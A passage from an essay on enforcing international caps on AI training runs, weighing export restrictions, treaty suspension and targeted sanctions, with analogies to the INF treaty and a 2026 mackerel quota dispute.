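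Finally, the partners need to restore access when the problem is fixed, on terms they announced at the start. Otherwise Arland has no reason to improve after the restriction begins. Pew found in 2016 that the Commission was most likely to lift a card when a government had shown political will, which again raises the question of motive. Arland can easily profess goodwill, so its partners would learn more from whether its inspectors catch the next staged violation. They could also resume deliveries gradually to guard against relapses like those in Panama and Ghana.

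### A violator too important to punish

This sequence would probably fail if the violator were the United States or China. Suppose both have agreed to cap training runs, and one lets a company exceed the cap and says it could not have known. The violator may not need other countries' chips or inspectors, and broad trade sanctions would hurt the countries that imposed them. It may also have kept enforcement out of the treaty. Hovi and Skodvin note that the Paris climate agreement has no enforcement provisions, although the earlier Kyoto Protocol had them.

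The other power could still suspend its own obligations without any finding about motive. Suspension is easy, because a government only has to stop restraining its own companies. It removes the advantage that the violator gained by being the only one to ignore the cap. A violator that prefers mutual restraint to an open race also has reason to fear suspension.

Suspending the agreement cannot undo a model that exceeds the cap, and it may lead to a second one, which would add to the danger the cap was meant to reduce. Suspension will not deter a power that expects to win the race. It also rewards anyone on the other side who wanted an excuse to leave. In February 2019 the United States suspended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, saying that a Russian missile violated it. Russia denied the violation and suspended the treaty as well, and the treaty ended that August.

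The effects of a mistake would also last longer than in Green and Porter's cartel. After a price war, the firms can return to restraint and the market recovers. If two powers suspend the cap because of a false alarm, the models their companies train in the meantime will still exist when the cap returns.

A safer form of suspension would leave the cap in place and withdraw benefits from the violator, such as access to data centres in other countries, shared research or purchases of its AI services. Fishing again offers an example. Russia gave itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes of North-East Atlantic mackerel for 2026. The other members of the regional fisheries commission responded by restricting Russia's fishing rather than by catching more themselves. They agreed to limit Russian catches in international waters to 1,495 tonnes and, from 28 August, to refuse refuelling and transfers at sea for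 catches above that limit, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters* (2026). The EU, Britain and Iceland also closed their ports to vessels carrying the excess.

Russia objected, but the measures did not need its consent. It can still land mackerel at home, just as a great power could still train models in its own data centres. Its partners can make the violation less useful and more expensive without taking on more hardship than they can bear, but they probably cannot stop it.
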